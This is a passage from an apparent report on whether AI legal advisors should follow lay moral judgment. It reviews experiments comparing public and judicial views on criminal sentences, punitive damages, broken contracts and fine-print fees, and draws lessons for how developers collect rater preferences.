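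The sentencing options also changed how the public compared with the judges. In the fraud case, lay people who could only choose prison were much harsher than the judges, while those with all the options were about as harsh as the judges. In the bank robbery case, the prison-only group was about as harsh as the judges, and the group with all the options was far milder. A researcher who tested only one of these groups could have concluded that the public was punitive or that it was lenient, depending on the group.

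The gap was much larger for fines and community service, which the public always used more than judges did. Two-thirds of the lay people who could fine the bank robber did so, and 85% ordered community service, typically around 140 hours. None of the 55 real bank robbers or 111 real fraudsters received community service, and judges rarely imposed fines. Even in the marijuana case, where judges used these penalties most, the public used them more. In that case, 77% of the participants with all the options gave no prison time, and 90% ordered community service. When prison was the only option, just 42% gave none, so many people seem to have used prison because they had no other way to punish.

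Lay people also raised fines and community service somewhat as the crime became more serious, whereas judges reserved them for minor cases. The federal guidelines calculate prison terms in detail but give little direction on anything else, which may help explain the judges' habits. Mott and Solomon suggest the guidelines should instead produce a range for total restraint, with about a third served as supervised release unless the judge decides otherwise.

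Judges may have good reasons for avoiding these penalties that the participants did not know about. An offender who leaves prison with a large fine and a low-paid job can easily fall behind on payments, return to court and end up back in prison. The online participants read one or two paragraphs about John, with nothing about his income, his debts or the probation office's workload. Real judges receive a report on the offender's family, health, education and employment.

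Congress also influenced the judges' sentences. Every bank robber in the sample faced a five-year mandatory minimum for the gun, and the search covered only cocaine cases with a statutory minimum of ten or fifteen years. Mott and Solomon found that the extra five years for a gun did not explain the cocaine results, but they had no cocaine cases without the ten-year minimum for comparison. The judges' typical sentence of eight years was below that minimum, which federal law allows in some cases, such as when a defendant helps the prosecution. The lay people may therefore have disagreed with the statute more than with the judges' own opinions.

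### Why the studies disagree

The Dutch experiment showed that case information makes people milder, but this cannot explain the whole pattern. Dutch people with a full file were harsher than judges, while Nordic people with a short vignette chose less prison than judges. General knowledge about crime and punishment seems to affect the sentences people choose in particular cases even less. Kääriäinen found that Finns with more of this knowledge had less punitive attitudes, yet they chose the same sentences as other people for five of the seven vignettes. They were slightly milder on street violence and harsher on sexual abuse of a child. For developers who want informed public judgment, teaching people crime statistics is therefore a poor substitute for showing them the case file.

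The mix of crimes explains more. Lay people were milder than judges on property crime in Tasmania, tax fraud in Finland and fraud in Switzerland. They were harshest relative to judges when the victim was a small child or the offender's partner. A study will therefore find a lenient public if it includes many burglaries, but may not if it includes many sexual offences. Mott and Solomon's fraud case seems to be an exception, because participants who could only choose prison were harsher than the judges. But its victims were families about to lose their homes, whereas tax fraud has no victim a reader can picture.

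The judges' sentences also vary by country, so they are not a fixed standard for comparison. A juror who thinks five years is right is milder than an American federal judge who gives ten and harsher than a Finnish judge who gives two. Long federal sentences make Gwin's jurors more likely to look lenient, but they cannot explain why the Dutch and Nordic results differ, since courts in all those countries are mild by American standards.

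Jurors differ from survey respondents in several ways. Jurors have watched the offender for days and taken responsibility for convicting him, while survey respondents have chosen to take part. Respondents' higher education may matter less than critics fear. In Finland, higher education was associated with less punitive attitudes, but with milder sentences only for tax fraud and, slightly, for drug smuggling. A fair test of how the jurors' experience affects their sentencing would give the written file from a trial to people who had not attended it and compare their sentences with the jurors'. The national Australian study came close to this when it gave vignettes from real cases to respondents who had not sat on a jury.

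The Tasmanian results suggest that jurors who had watched the man with the hammer give evidence would split fairly evenly between harsher and lighter sentences than the judge's, as they did in other violent cases. The Dutch results suggest that people who read his file would want a harsher sentence than the judge's. Both groups would probably ask for less prison if the researchers also offered supervision and unpaid work as options. "Informed public judgment" is therefore too vague an instruction for an AI advisor unless the developer specifies whose judgment it is, what those people saw and which sentences they could choose. The table shows how the main studies differed on these points.

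| Study | Sample | Material | Direction of the gap | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasmania, Australian Institute of Criminology | 698 jurors, 138 trials | The jurors' own trial and the arguments on sentence | 52% milder than the judge, 44% harsher | Only 36% responded, and no offender had pleaded guilty |
| Victoria, *Measuring jurors' views on sentencing* | 987 jurors, 124 trials | The jurors' own trial | 62% milder, but 36% where the victim was a child under 12 | Volunteers, and again no guilty pleas |
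| Gwin's American jurors, in Mott and Solomon | 261 jurors, 22 federal cases | The jurors' own trial | Jurors' average about half the judges' | Few cases, and individual ones went the other way |
| Netherlands, de Keijser and colleagues | 917 lay people, 180 judges | Full case file or newspaper report | Public harsher, even with the file | Nobody saw the offender |
| Nordic countries, Balvig and colleagues | Lay people in five countries, with judges for comparison | Telephone questions, vignettes, filmed mock trial | Harsher by telephone, less prison than judges in the other two | Dispute over the list of punishments |
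| Switzerland, Kuhn | Lay people and judges | Written cases | Public harsher by the mean but not by the median | A few extreme answers decide the result |
| Finland, Kääriäinen | 1,251 lay people, 192 judges | Seven vignettes | Public harsher in kind of punishment for five crimes of seven, judges harsher in length of prison for all five compared | Judges applied current practice, lay people their own views |
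| United States, Mott and Solomon | 237 lay people, 630 federal cases | Four vignettes, compared with similar real cases | Varies with the crime and the options, but the public always uses more fines and community service | Judges knew far more and faced mandatory minimums |

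## Experiments on why people punish and what happens when law departs from their views

Two people may both give a robber armed with a hammer four years in prison, one because he deserves it and the other because it might discourage other robbers. If the next robbery is just as wicked but much harder to solve, only the second person has a reason to want a longer sentence. An AI legal advisor trained only on their answers to the first case could not tell which person had which motive. Psychologists can identify the motive by changing one fact at a time and seeing whether people change the sentence.

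### Which facts change a sentence

Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002), in *Why Do We Punish?*, used this method to compare deterrence with retribution, which they call just deserts. They chose it over simply asking people for their reasons because people tend to endorse every justification a researcher offers and may not know which one motivates them.

Different facts matter for deterrence and for desert. Deterrence depends on the expected penalty, which is roughly the penalty's severity multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If that chance falls from one in two to one in ten, the penalty has to be five times as heavy to discourage the crime equally. Publicity matters too, because a sentence that nobody hears about cannot deter anybody else. Somebody who punishes purely for desert can ignore both facts but needs to know how much harm the offender intended and why he acted. Before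 the main experiments, 117 students sorted such facts by theory, and about 72% of their answers matched the researchers'.

In the first experiment, 336 Princeton students each read about one offender. Some read about a man who had embezzled from his employer, and others about one who had illegally dumped toxic waste to increase his profits. In another version, the man always embezzled, but he either sent the money to the company's underpaid factory workers overseas or spent it on high living and gambling debts. Independently, the researchers described the crime as easy or hard to detect, or as likely to get little or much publicity. The more blameworthy versions raised the average sentence from 4.1 to 5.4 on a seven-point severity scale, or from several months in jail to slightly more than a year. Detection and publicity had no significant effect.

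A second experiment, on 329 students, strengthened the contrast by varying the offence and the motive together. The average sentence rose from three or four weeks to a year. Detection and publicity again made no difference, although the students' other answers showed they had noticed both.

Carlsmith and colleagues then described the two theories to 96 of these students and asked them to sentence the same offender again under each. The students gave nearly the same sentence for desert as they had at first (3.7 on the seven-point scale, compared with 3.8). Their sentences rose to 4.8 when they were sentencing for deterrence, whether or not the crime was hard to detect. If a developer told lay raters to "sentence for deterrence", they might likewise give longer sentences across the board, without the adjustment for difficulty of detection that the theory requires.

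The third experiment compared what 351 students said about punishment with what they did. When asked directly, they supported both theories, rating desert 5.4 out of 7 and deterrence 4.7. They also wanted the embezzler's company to spend more on preventing future crimes than on catching the culprit. Yet they did not raise the prevention budget when the crime was hard to detect. They raised it slightly when the embezzler's motive was worse, though motive has no obvious connection with prevention. The sentences they chose again varied only with the motive.

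Deterrence could also explain harsher sentences for more serious crimes. In the standard economic theory, the ideal fine equals the harm divided by the chance of getting caught, so a deterrence theorist would also punish toxic dumping more than embezzlement. The versions that changed only the motive for the same crime are therefore better evidence for desert. A gambler might be more likely to steal again than a man helping factory workers, but an earlier paper by the same team, *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment* (2000), found that varying the likelihood of future offences did not affect sentences either. Carlsmith and colleagues allow for exceptions in extraordinary circumstances.

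Elite university students sentencing business crimes are a narrow sample, but *On Justifying Punishment* (Carlsmith, 2008) used nationally representative samples and found a similar gap between people's words and actions. People supported laws designed to deter in the abstract, but rejected the consequences of those laws. A poll showing support for a "tough deterrent" is thus poor evidence that the same public would accept the resulting sentence for a particular offender.

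Carlsmith and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people think about deterrence when they consider a type of crime and about what the offender deserves when they consider an individual case. If so, a developer who asks the public to write sentencing rules will get a different standard from one who asks the same people to decide cases.

### Where legal training changes the reasoning

The law requires judges to consider several purposes of punishment, so they might weigh a case differently from lay people. In *Comparing sentencing judgments of judges and laypeople*, Watamura, Ioku and colleagues (2022) gave 50 active judges and 200 lay people an account of fatal child abuse. Participants chose a prison term for the father and indicated which justifications for punishment mattered to them. Lay people put more weight on retribution, while judges gave higher scores to incapacitation, general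 deterrence and rehabilitation, and chose shorter terms.

Judges and lay people looked the same when they rated each justification on a separate scale. They differed only on the group's other measure, which Watamura, Ioku and Wakebe (2022) tested on cases of child neglect in *Justification of Sentencing Decisions*. That measure makes people divide 100% among the four justifications, so anyone who gives retribution a smaller share must give more to the others. Judges and lay people may therefore value rehabilitation equally until they have to weigh it against retribution. Preference learning also forces a choice, so it could expose a difference between lay and legal raters that separate scores would hide. However, the experiment covers only one crime, and the death of an abused child is likely to bring out retribution more than a theft would.

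Lay people sometimes read the law more literally than legal experts do. Bystranowski, Janik and Próchnicki (2024), in *Uncertainty and Condemnation*, studied *proxy crimes*, which forbid conduct that seems harmless but stands in for a wrong that is hard to prove. For example, American law forbids splitting up a cash deposit so that the bank won't have to report it, partly because money launderers do this. Participants were most willing to convict someone of a proxy crime when there were signs of the underlying wrong. They convicted less often when the charge was the underlying wrong, on the same evidence, or when the charge was the proxy crime and nothing else looked suspicious.

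Lay people and legal experts disagreed, however, about what the offender was being punished for. Lay people took what Bystranowski and colleagues call a "naively legalistic" view, focusing on the offence as the law defines it. Experts saw the offence more as a means of addressing the underlying wrong. A model trained on the experts' views might represent the purpose of such laws more accurately, but it might also lengthen a sentence because of money laundering that no prosecutor had proved.

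Legal training seems to make less difference to how people respond to remorse. *Effective connectivity and criminal sentencing decisions*, a brain-imaging study, asked lay people and legal experts to rate the sentence in five fictitious murder cases from 0 (lightest) to 100 (heaviest). Every lay person and expert gave remorseful defendants a lighter sentence than the original and remorseless defendants a heavier one. So a developer would not have to choose between the public and the legal profession on whether the hammer robber's remorse should count, although the two might still disagree about how much.

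### Agreement on ranking and disagreement on years

If most people punish offenders because they deserve it, they may also agree about who deserves more punishment. In *Concordance and Conflict in Intuitions of Justice* (2007), Robinson and Kurzban asked people to rank 24 short crime stories by how much punishment the offender deserved. The stories ranged from minor offenses, such as taking two pies home from an all-you-can-eat buffet, to severe ones, such as kidnapping, torturing and killing a child.

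To measure agreement, they used Kendall's coefficient of concordance, W. For each story, the researcher adds up the ranks that all the participants gave it. If everybody agrees, the totals lie as far apart as they can, and if people rank at random, the totals are nearly equal. The coefficient is

W = S / S_max

where S is the sum of the squared differences between the totals and their average, and S_max is the value of S under perfect agreement. It runs from 0 to 1, and with many participants it is close to the average correlation between two people's rankings. Robinson and Kurzban obtained 0.88, according to their critics Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein (2013), in *Putting Desert in Its Place*, who found 0.836 when they gave twelve of the same stories to 264 other people.

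Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein doubted that desert alone explained this agreement, because the stories contained only facts about John's conduct and state of mind, and the question asked what he "deserved". They gave a second group of 266 people the same twelve stories, but added a fact about John's risk or prospects of reform to six of the stories. Both groups saw the stories in pairs and chose which offender should be punished more. In the table, the second crime in each pair is the one most people normally rank as worse.

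| Pair of crimes | Fact added | Ranked the first crime as worse, without the added fact | Ranked the first crime as worse, with the added fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking pies from a buffet; stealing a T-shirt | The T-shirt thief apologises and pays | 6% | 41% |
| Stealing a drill; stealing a microwave | The drill thief has served time for a similar theft | 25% | 81% |
| A slap at a shop; a head-butt at a football game | The man who head-butted completes anger therapy | 25% | 63% |
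| An assault at a station; a robbery with a beating | The attacker at the station vows to do it again | 20% | 52% |
| A death caused by pit bulls; the death of a baby in a car | The owner hides his dogs | 22% | 33% |
| Burning a woman to death; raping and killing a child | The woman's killer is a psychopath | 9% | 11% |

The added facts reversed the majority's choice in three pairs but made little difference in the worst killings. People in the second group still agreed with one another, with a coefficient of 0.816, but they ranked the crimes in a different order. A ranking that a developer collects from bare descriptions of crimes may therefore change when people are given the facts a judge would have in the file.

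Whether these results count against desert depends on how desert is defined. Many people would say that a thief who apologises and pays compensation deserves less punishment, or that one who has stolen before deserves more. Robinson has elsewhere classed apology and remorse as factors outside desert, so the findings are hard to reconcile with his version of the theory. People who take account of therapy after the offence, or a vow to repeat it, are more clearly considering the future. In a further experiment on the same people, descriptions of effective treatment programmes reduced the average prison time for four repeat offenders by 32% to 51%. People who ignore detection rates may therefore still care about prevention when they are offered a practical way to stop a particular offender.

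Participants also disagreed when no fact was added. The first column of percentages shows that between a fifth and a quarter of them went against the majority in four of the six pairs. A coefficient above 0.8 is easier to reach when the list runs from stolen pies to murdered children, because people can easily tell the extremes apart, but a judge more often has to compare one robbery with another.

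Agreement largely disappeared when Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein asked participants to choose actual sentences from 30 options, ranging from no liability to the death penalty. For the robbery with a beating, the average was about four years, but the range within two standard deviations, which should include about 95% of answers, was from no punishment to 13 years. Only 18% of participants chose the most popular sentence. For the baby who died in a car, the range was from two weeks to execution.

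Robinson, in *Judgments about Justice as a Human Universal*, accepts that people do not agree on specific sentences but thinks their ranking of cases can supply them. He argues that people can distinguish a great many cases, while the number of meaningfully different punishments is limited. Once a legislature has fixed the maximum, each case must therefore fit between its neighbours, which gives it a particular sentence. But a fixed maximum leaves the amounts below it open. If the maximum is twenty years, the same ranking could give a robber four years or fifteen. The maximum is also among the things people dispute most, as arguments over the death penalty show.

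The choice of crimes is also a problem. Braman, Kahan and Hoffman (2010), in *A Core of Agreement*, quote Robinson and his co-authors explaining that they built the 24 stories only from principles that they knew nearly everyone agreed on. This is a fair way to show that a shared core exists, but it cannot show how much of the criminal law the core covers. Braman and colleagues argue that judgments of wrongdoing vary significantly between cultural groups, even if the mental processes behind them are largely universal.

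Robinson and Kurzban limit their claim to physical aggression, taking without consent and deception in transactions. Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein note that the same researchers found significant disagreement about where to rank drug possession, prostitution, abortion and even rape. *Disagreements about Justice* (2013) also reports that agreement breaks down as the facts move away from these core wrongs. It adds that some people are harsher than others in all cases, which can hide agreement about which offender is worse.

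The hammer robbery is within the core, so lay rankings could be a useful check on an advisor's recommendation. If the advisor recommended more punishment for this man than for a robber who had broken the assistant's jaw in an otherwise identical case, most people would rightly suspect a mistake. In a drugs case, the same check would depend much more on whom the developer had asked.

### Unjust outcomes and cooperation with the law

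Robinson wants the law to use these shared judgments. *Empirical desert* is the proposal that criminal law should track the community's measured judgments of what offenders deserve. Philosophers may reach other conclusions about true desert, but the proposal rests on a prediction about behaviour. According to Robinson, Goodwin and Reisig (2010), in *The Disutility of Injustice*, people who trust the law's moral judgment are more likely to report crimes and give evidence, to think less of those whom the courts convict, and to obey when they are unsure whether something is wrong. Unjust sentences would weaken that trust and so increase crime. (Robinson and Wilt (2021), in *Undemocratic Crimes*, add a democratic argument, which does not depend on the prediction.)

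To test the prediction, Robinson and colleagues first asked 59 people to rate their agreement with eight statements on a scale from 1 to 9, with 5 meaning "unsure". In two of the statements, for instance, the participants would take a handgun found in an alley to the police, or go back to pay a restaurant they had mistakenly left without paying. The participants then sentenced seven real offenders and learned what had happened to them. Five had received far more punishment than most people thought right, and two had escaped punishment. One man got fifty years for consensual sex with a girl he reasonably believed to be eighteen, while a serial rapist went free because his father was a diplomat. The participants then imagined living in a place whose courts had produced all seven outcomes, and rated the eight statements again.

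Their average agreement fell from 6.2 to 5.3, or from mild agreement to roughly "unsure". The largest drop was on returning to the restaurant, from 7.15 to 5.71. People who answer the same questions twice may guess what the researchers hope to find, so in a second experiment each participant answered only once. The 207 participants were randomly assigned to read either the seven unjust outcomes or seven that roughly matched lay opinion. Average agreement was 5.1 in the first group and 5.8 in the second, and six of the eight questions differed significantly in the predicted direction.

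In the first experiment, Robinson and colleagues also asked four similar questions but left them out of the analysis because the answers did not change. Including them would have made the average drop about 0.6 points instead of 0.9. The second experiment is better evidence because it asked new people the same eight questions. Even there, a lower score may not mean less respect for the law. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that someone living under erratic and brutal courts might stay away from the restaurant for fear of arrest.

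They also looked for the effect outside the laboratory, in a national telephone survey from 2000. The survey included 141 Americans who had recently been jurors or witnesses in a criminal case, or lived with someone who had. Those who thought local courts handled crime well were more willing to go to court over a similar dispute in future. The correlation was 0.28, so opinion of the courts accounted for about 8% of the variation in willingness. Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein object that "handling" a case well could refer to fair procedure as much as to a just sentence. The legal psychologist Tom Tyler, whose work Robinson had cited in support, has since written that obedience depends on fair procedures by police and courts rather than on whether people like the outcomes.

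Most of these studies record only what people say they would do. Robinson and colleagues describe an exception, a 2008 experiment by Elizabeth Mullen and Janice Nadler. The researchers gave 137 students a newspaper report of a doctor's trial for an illegal late abortion, which ended in either a guilty or a not guilty verdict. They also lent the students pens that they had secretly numbered. Students with strong pro-choice views who read of a guilty verdict were substantially more likely to keep theirs. This was real dishonesty, but a pen is worth very little, and the verdict concerned one of the most divisive moral questions in America.

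Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein tried to find the effect with less extreme cases and mostly failed. They told 236 people, and then another 289, about sentences that were either close to the lay average or far from it. The second round included a twenty-year sentence for stealing a T-shirt. People who read the reasonable sentences and people who read the absurd ones did not differ significantly in their willingness to break minor laws or to cooperate. The second round had about as many people in each condition as Robinson's second experiment, so its size alone does not explain the different result. If anything, people who read the most irrational sentences said they were less likely to break the law, perhaps because they feared such a court.

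They also tested how long the effect lasts, on 193 law students. Those who had just read about unjust laws, or about a blameworthy man who escaped prosecution, scored about 38 on a scale of willingness to break the law, compared with about 35 for those who had read nothing. Among other students, who answered the same questions seven to ten days after the reading, the difference was not significant. The delayed groups had about 35 readers of each kind of story, so the test could have missed a small lasting effect. Moreover, Robinson's theory concerns people who hear of injustice repeatedly, and neither side has tested that.

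These experiments support the claim that people largely agree on how to rank familiar crimes when given the same facts. They also support the weaker claim that stories of flagrant injustice can slightly reduce people's stated willingness to cooperate with the law, at least for a short time. They do not show that unpopular sentences increase crime in a country, or that following public opinion would prevent more crime than treatment or deterrence.

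The evidence is even weaker as a reason for an AI advisor to depart from a guideline in an individual case. Robinson and colleagues used outcomes that almost everybody rejects, such as a fifty-year sentence for a reasonable mistake about a girl's age. The hammer robber might get three years or five. The answers to the robbery with a beating suggest that many people would object to either sentence, and most people would never hear of it.

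## Experiments on damages, broken contracts and small print

People who rank crimes in nearly the same order can still choose very different prison terms. In civil disputes between private parties, the remedy is usually money, which has no maximum comparable to a life sentence. Civil courts also normally compensate claimants rather than punish defendants, so an AI legal advisor that followed lay morality would often ask for more than a court would award. In disputes over small print, though, an advisor that shared the public's beliefs about the law might tell people to pay charges they could challenge.

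### Agreement about outrage and disagreement about dollars

Damages in American law usually only compensate the victim. But for some *torts*, which are civil wrongs other than a breach of contract, such as selling a dangerous product, the jury may add *punitive damages* if the defendant behaved outrageously. One reason is deterrence. Suppose a faulty heater causes each victim a loss of $200,000 but only one victim in four sues. The manufacturer pays for all the harm only if each victim who sues receives $800,000, of which $600,000 is punitive. The other reason is retribution, but jurors have no similar way to calculate how much money would express the community's outrage.

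Juries' punitive awards can look arbitrary. *Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Hastie and colleagues, 2002) describes two identical cases against the carmaker BMW, argued in the same Alabama court before the same judge. One jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages and the other awarded none. In the $4 million case, BMW had sold a repainted car as new, and the buyer's compensation was $4,000. The Supreme Court later held the award unconstitutional because it was "grossly excessive".

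*Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998) looked for the source of such differences. Its 899 participants, recruited from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas, each read ten short cases in which an injured customer sued a company. They were told to assume that the customer had already won $200,000 in compensation. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, from 0 to 6; another rated how severely it should be punished, on the same scale; and a third named a sum in punitive damages. The size of the company also varied, as did the harm to the customer in four of the cases, which made 28 versions in all.

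Different sections of the public agreed closely about punishment. *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997), a less technical account of the same study, compared the average ratings of men and women, of Black, white and Hispanic people, and of people of different ages and incomes. The typical correlation between two groups was 0.99. Women were slightly more severe than men but ranked the cases in almost the same order. These averages hide much disagreement between individuals.

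The researchers then tested how much a verdict would depend on who sat on the jury. For each case they drew twelve answers at random, took the median as the jury's verdict, and repeated the process with new draws. The first and second verdicts correlated at 0.87 for outrage and 0.89 for punishment, but only 0.42 for dollar awards. The table shows five of the 28 versions, all with a large company as defendant.

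| Plaintiff | Average punishment rating (0 to 6) | Median award | Range covering about 95% of simulated juries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joan (more serious harm) | 5.14 | $2,000,000 | $500,000 to $15,000,000 |
| Thomas | 4.95 | $560,000 | $200,000 to $2,750,000 |
| Susan | 3.27 | $300,000 | $100,000 to $1,000,000 |
| Janet (more serious harm) | 2.39 | $287,500 | $0 to $1,500,000 |
| Sarah | 0.51 | $0 | $0 to $1,000 |

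Most people thought the company in Thomas's case deserved far more punishment than the one in Janet's. Yet a severe jury could make the company in Janet's case pay $1.5 million, while a lenient jury could make the one in Thomas's pay only $200,000.

Sunstein and colleagues attribute the scatter to the scale people had to use. A rating from 0 to 6 has a fixed top and bottom, while a dollar scale starts at zero and has no upper limit. Nobody had told the participants what sum a moderately bad case was worth. Psychologists who ask people to rate the loudness of sounds on an open-ended scale usually supply such a reference point, called a *modulus*. Without one, each person invents their own standard and applies it fairly consistently.

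Two jurors can agree on how blameworthy two companies are and still choose very different damages. Both might rate the first company's conduct 2 out of 6 and the second's 5 out of 6, and think the second should pay two and a half times as much. But one juror thinks in hundreds of thousands and chooses $100,000 and $250,000, while the other thinks in millions and chooses $2 million and $5 million. If the first juror's view prevails in the worse case and the second juror's in the milder one, the less blameworthy company pays eight times as much as the other.

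To keep the agreement and remove much of the scatter, Sunstein and colleagues propose that juries rate punishment from 0 to 6 and courts convert the rating into dollars, using a formula based on the answers of a large sample of the public. In their data, this brought the award closer to the public's median in 25 of the 28 versions, and in the typical case it cut the error by more than half. The formula makes awards predictable, but this is not evidence that the amounts are right, because the formula averages the same private standards. Sunstein and colleagues therefore also consider having judges or officials set the amount, as judges do in criminal sentencing.

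Developers of AI advisors could use the same remedy, asking lay people how serious a wrong is and taking the amounts from previous awards or a statutory scale. Showing raters several cases together would also help. People who saw one case alone tended to place it near the middle of the scale, and they distinguished better between mild and serious cases when they could compare them. Preference learning usually doesn't let raters compare cases, because both answers they see concern the same one.

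Discussion is less likely to help. Kahneman and colleagues later studied over 500 mock juries, with more than 3,000 members in total, and found that deliberation made awards more erratic, with large awards becoming much larger and small ones smaller. The Nordic focus groups became more lenient about prison after talking, so the effect of discussion seems to depend on the case and the scale.

The study covers only injuries from products, and Sunstein and colleagues think groups might disagree more about civil rights or the environment. Exxon paid for the research while it was fighting a $5 billion punitive award over an oil spill, though the company had no part in the analysis. Other researchers have found real awards fairly predictable when measured on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase counts as the same distance. Sunstein and colleagues accept this but reply that companies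 pay in dollars, so a tenfold difference between identical cases is still unfair.

### Why contract law does not punish, and why people want it to

Suppose the caterer from the earlier example cancels the £5,000 wedding booking because another client offers £9,000 for the same date. The couple's damages would still be £2,000, the extra cost of a replacement. *Expecting Specific Performance* (Wilkinson-Ryan, Hoffman and Campbell, 2023) states that most American jurisdictions refuse punitive damages even for a malicious breach of contract, unless the defendant also committed a tort.

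Economists defend this rule because it allows what they call an *efficient breach*, in which somebody gains and nobody loses. After paying £2,000 in damages, the caterer keeps £7,000 instead of £5,000, the couple still get their meal for a net £5,000, and the other client gets the caterer she wanted. If the court doubled the damages, he would gain nothing by switching and would turn down the more valuable booking.

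Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman (2010), in *Breach Is For Suckers*, describe two other reasons. Full compensation lets people rely on a bargain without having to prove later what they gave up for it, such as the other caterers the couple turned away. Keeping blame out of the calculation may also make disputes easier to settle, because the parties argue about invoices rather than who behaved badly. But they note that damages often fall short of the loss in practice, partly because litigation is expensive and courts exclude losses that the claimant cannot prove with enough certainty.

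Most lay people reject the idea that a contract is a choice between performing and paying damages. Wilkinson-Ryan and Baron (2009), in *Moral Judgment and Moral Heuristics in Breach of Contract*, gave people online questionnaires about broken contracts. In the first study, participants were more punitive towards a contractor who broke the agreement to make more money than towards one who broke it to avoid losing money.

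In the second study, participants set lower damages when the parties discussed compensation before the breach than when the contractor had already broken the agreement. The third study compared two causes of the same loss. Either a contractor abandoned a home renovation for a better-paid job, or a neighbour's carelessness caused a gas leak that stopped the work. Participants mostly wanted the neighbour to pay for the loss, but they wanted to punish the contractor as well. American law, by contrast, allows punitive damages for some torts but hardly ever for a breach of contract.

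Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman report that participants set damages at an average of 2.19 times the loss, which in the wedding example would be £4,380, though a few very large awards could have raised that average. Participants rated the breach above 5 on a scale where 7 meant "extremely immoral", even though many had just awarded more than full compensation. The preference for performance is easier to interpret than the average award. Three-quarters thought the contractor ought to do the work rather than pay damages, and two-thirds thought a court should order him to.

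Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman think a broken contract makes the victim feel like a "sucker". In their experiments, outrage depended on whether the victim had agreed to the deal, whether the other party profited at the victim's expense, and whether he did so on purpose. The careless neighbour meets none of these conditions. The theory also explains why a caterer who cancels to care for a sick child provokes less anger than one who cancels for a richer client, even when the couple's bill is the same.

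### What people expect a court to order

Lawyers call an order to carry out the contract *specific performance*. American courts mostly reserve it for land, unique goods and a few other cases, partly because supervising an unwilling builder is difficult. In Germany and many other civil-law countries, it is in principle the standard remedy, although claimants do not usually ask for it. A lay preference for performance may therefore conflict with American law but agree with German law.

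Wilkinson-Ryan and colleagues asked 1,010 people to estimate the chance that a court would order a party to perform the contract in five kinds of dispute. In one, a carpenter abandoned a half-built deck. The average estimate was 63%, compared with 44% among participants who read the same story with an added sentence saying the court could make the carpenter pay $3,000 instead. Estimates fell in all five disputes, though by only seven percentage points for a merger between two car dealerships.

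This explains an earlier and apparently contrary result. When the legal scholar Matthew Seligman asked people to choose between an order to build a deck and an award of money, only 23% expected the order. They had learned from the list of options that money was possible. A belief that shifts by nineteen points because of one sentence is a poor standard for an AI advisor to follow. The view that a deliberate breach is wrong seems much firmer, since people held it even when the victim was fully compensated.

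Correct information about the law can also change how people behave. In another experiment, Wilkinson-Ryan and colleagues asked 401 people to imagine that they had agreed to sell a used car for $11,500 and that a neighbour then offered $18,000. Some read that a court might make them pay the first buyer only $1,500, which would leave them $5,000 better off than keeping their word would. Those who learned that damages were a possible remedy were significantly more willing to break the agreement. An AI advisor that explained contract law accurately to millions of users might therefore cause more broken promises. Most participants in these studies would not welcome that, although an economist might consider many of the breaches efficient.

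### Small print after a lie

In disputes about small print, lay people are often stricter than the law. A signed contract normally binds people to terms they did not read and overrides earlier conversations, so that others can rely on the signature. But American law makes an exception for fraud. Someone who signed because of a lie about something important can usually cancel the contract, even if the small print contradicts the lie. Without this exception, a dishonest seller could promise anything and protect himself with a clause he knew nobody would read.

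In *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019) tested whether people know this. They described a car buyer called William, who joins a payment plan after a salesman tells him it has no fees. He signs without reading the terms, which include a charge of $2.99 per payment, or several hundred dollars over five years. The story came from a real case, in which the company had to refund customers $1.5 million and waive another $1 million in fees.

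The researchers asked 57 lay people and 57 students and alumni, mostly from Harvard Law School, whether they agreed with three statements. The table shows the share of each group that agreed.

| Statement | Lay people | Legally trained people |
|---|---|---|
| A court would probably make William pay | 84% | 51% |
| William consented to the fees | 62% | 38% |
| It is fair to make William pay | 32% | 21% |

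The two groups differed significantly on the first two statements but not on fairness, although the sample may have been too small to detect a real gap of eleven points. Lay people mostly thought the fees were unfair but expected a court to enforce them. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) found that language models also judge hidden fees more enforceable than fair. The legally trained group was split, with half expecting William to lose. Most of them were still students, and a lawyer who handles consumer cases might have been more confident.

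*Formalism* means deciding by the legal rule and ignoring legally irrelevant facts, such as sympathy for a party. These lay people were more formalist than the law, because they treated the signature as decisive and disregarded a lie that the law considers highly relevant. In a later experiment with 151 people, Furth-Matzkin and Sommers found that once the fee was in the small print, it made little difference whether the seller had lied, even when they asked participants whether a court *should* enforce the contract. Public opinion about hidden terms therefore depends on the wording of the question, since people tend to sympathize with William when asked about fairness but defer to the document when asked about enforcement.

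The belief that the contract is binding discourages people from complaining. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers asked 100 other people what they would do in the buyer's place. When the fee appeared in the small print, 73% said they would accept it and 10% mentioned legal action. When the seller told the same lie but the contract did not mention the fee, only 15% would accept it and 57% mentioned legal action. Real customers probably complain less often than they say they would, but the difference between the groups is still large. A clause nobody read can therefore protect a dishonest company from complaints and legal action.

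Telling people about consumer protection law weakened but did not eliminate their belief that a signed contract is final. An AI advisor would therefore have to do more than mention that such laws exist. It could explain that the salesman's promise matters, ask whether William kept the flyer advertising "no fee" financing, and tell him where to complain. An advisor that had learned from lay people's expectations would be more likely to tell him that he should have read the contract.

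### What this means for settlement advice

Few disputes reach a judge. The parties usually negotiate with the likely legal result in mind, but Wilkinson-Ryan and colleagues point out that they are guided by what they believe the law to be. Mistaken beliefs can prevent a settlement that would suit both sides.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the couple sue the caterer for their £2,000 and have an 80% chance of winning. Each side would spend £400 on costs that it could not recover. On average, a trial would be worth £1,600 − £400 = £1,200 to the couple and would cost the caterer £1,600 + £400 = £2,000, so both would do better to settle for any sum between those two. If the couple believe that the court will punish the caterer by awarding £4,400, they will value their claim at £3,120 and refuse any offer he could sensibly make. An accurate forecast from an AI advisor would make agreement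 possible again. In William's case the error is in the opposite direction, and someone who believes that he owes the fees will never open negotiations.

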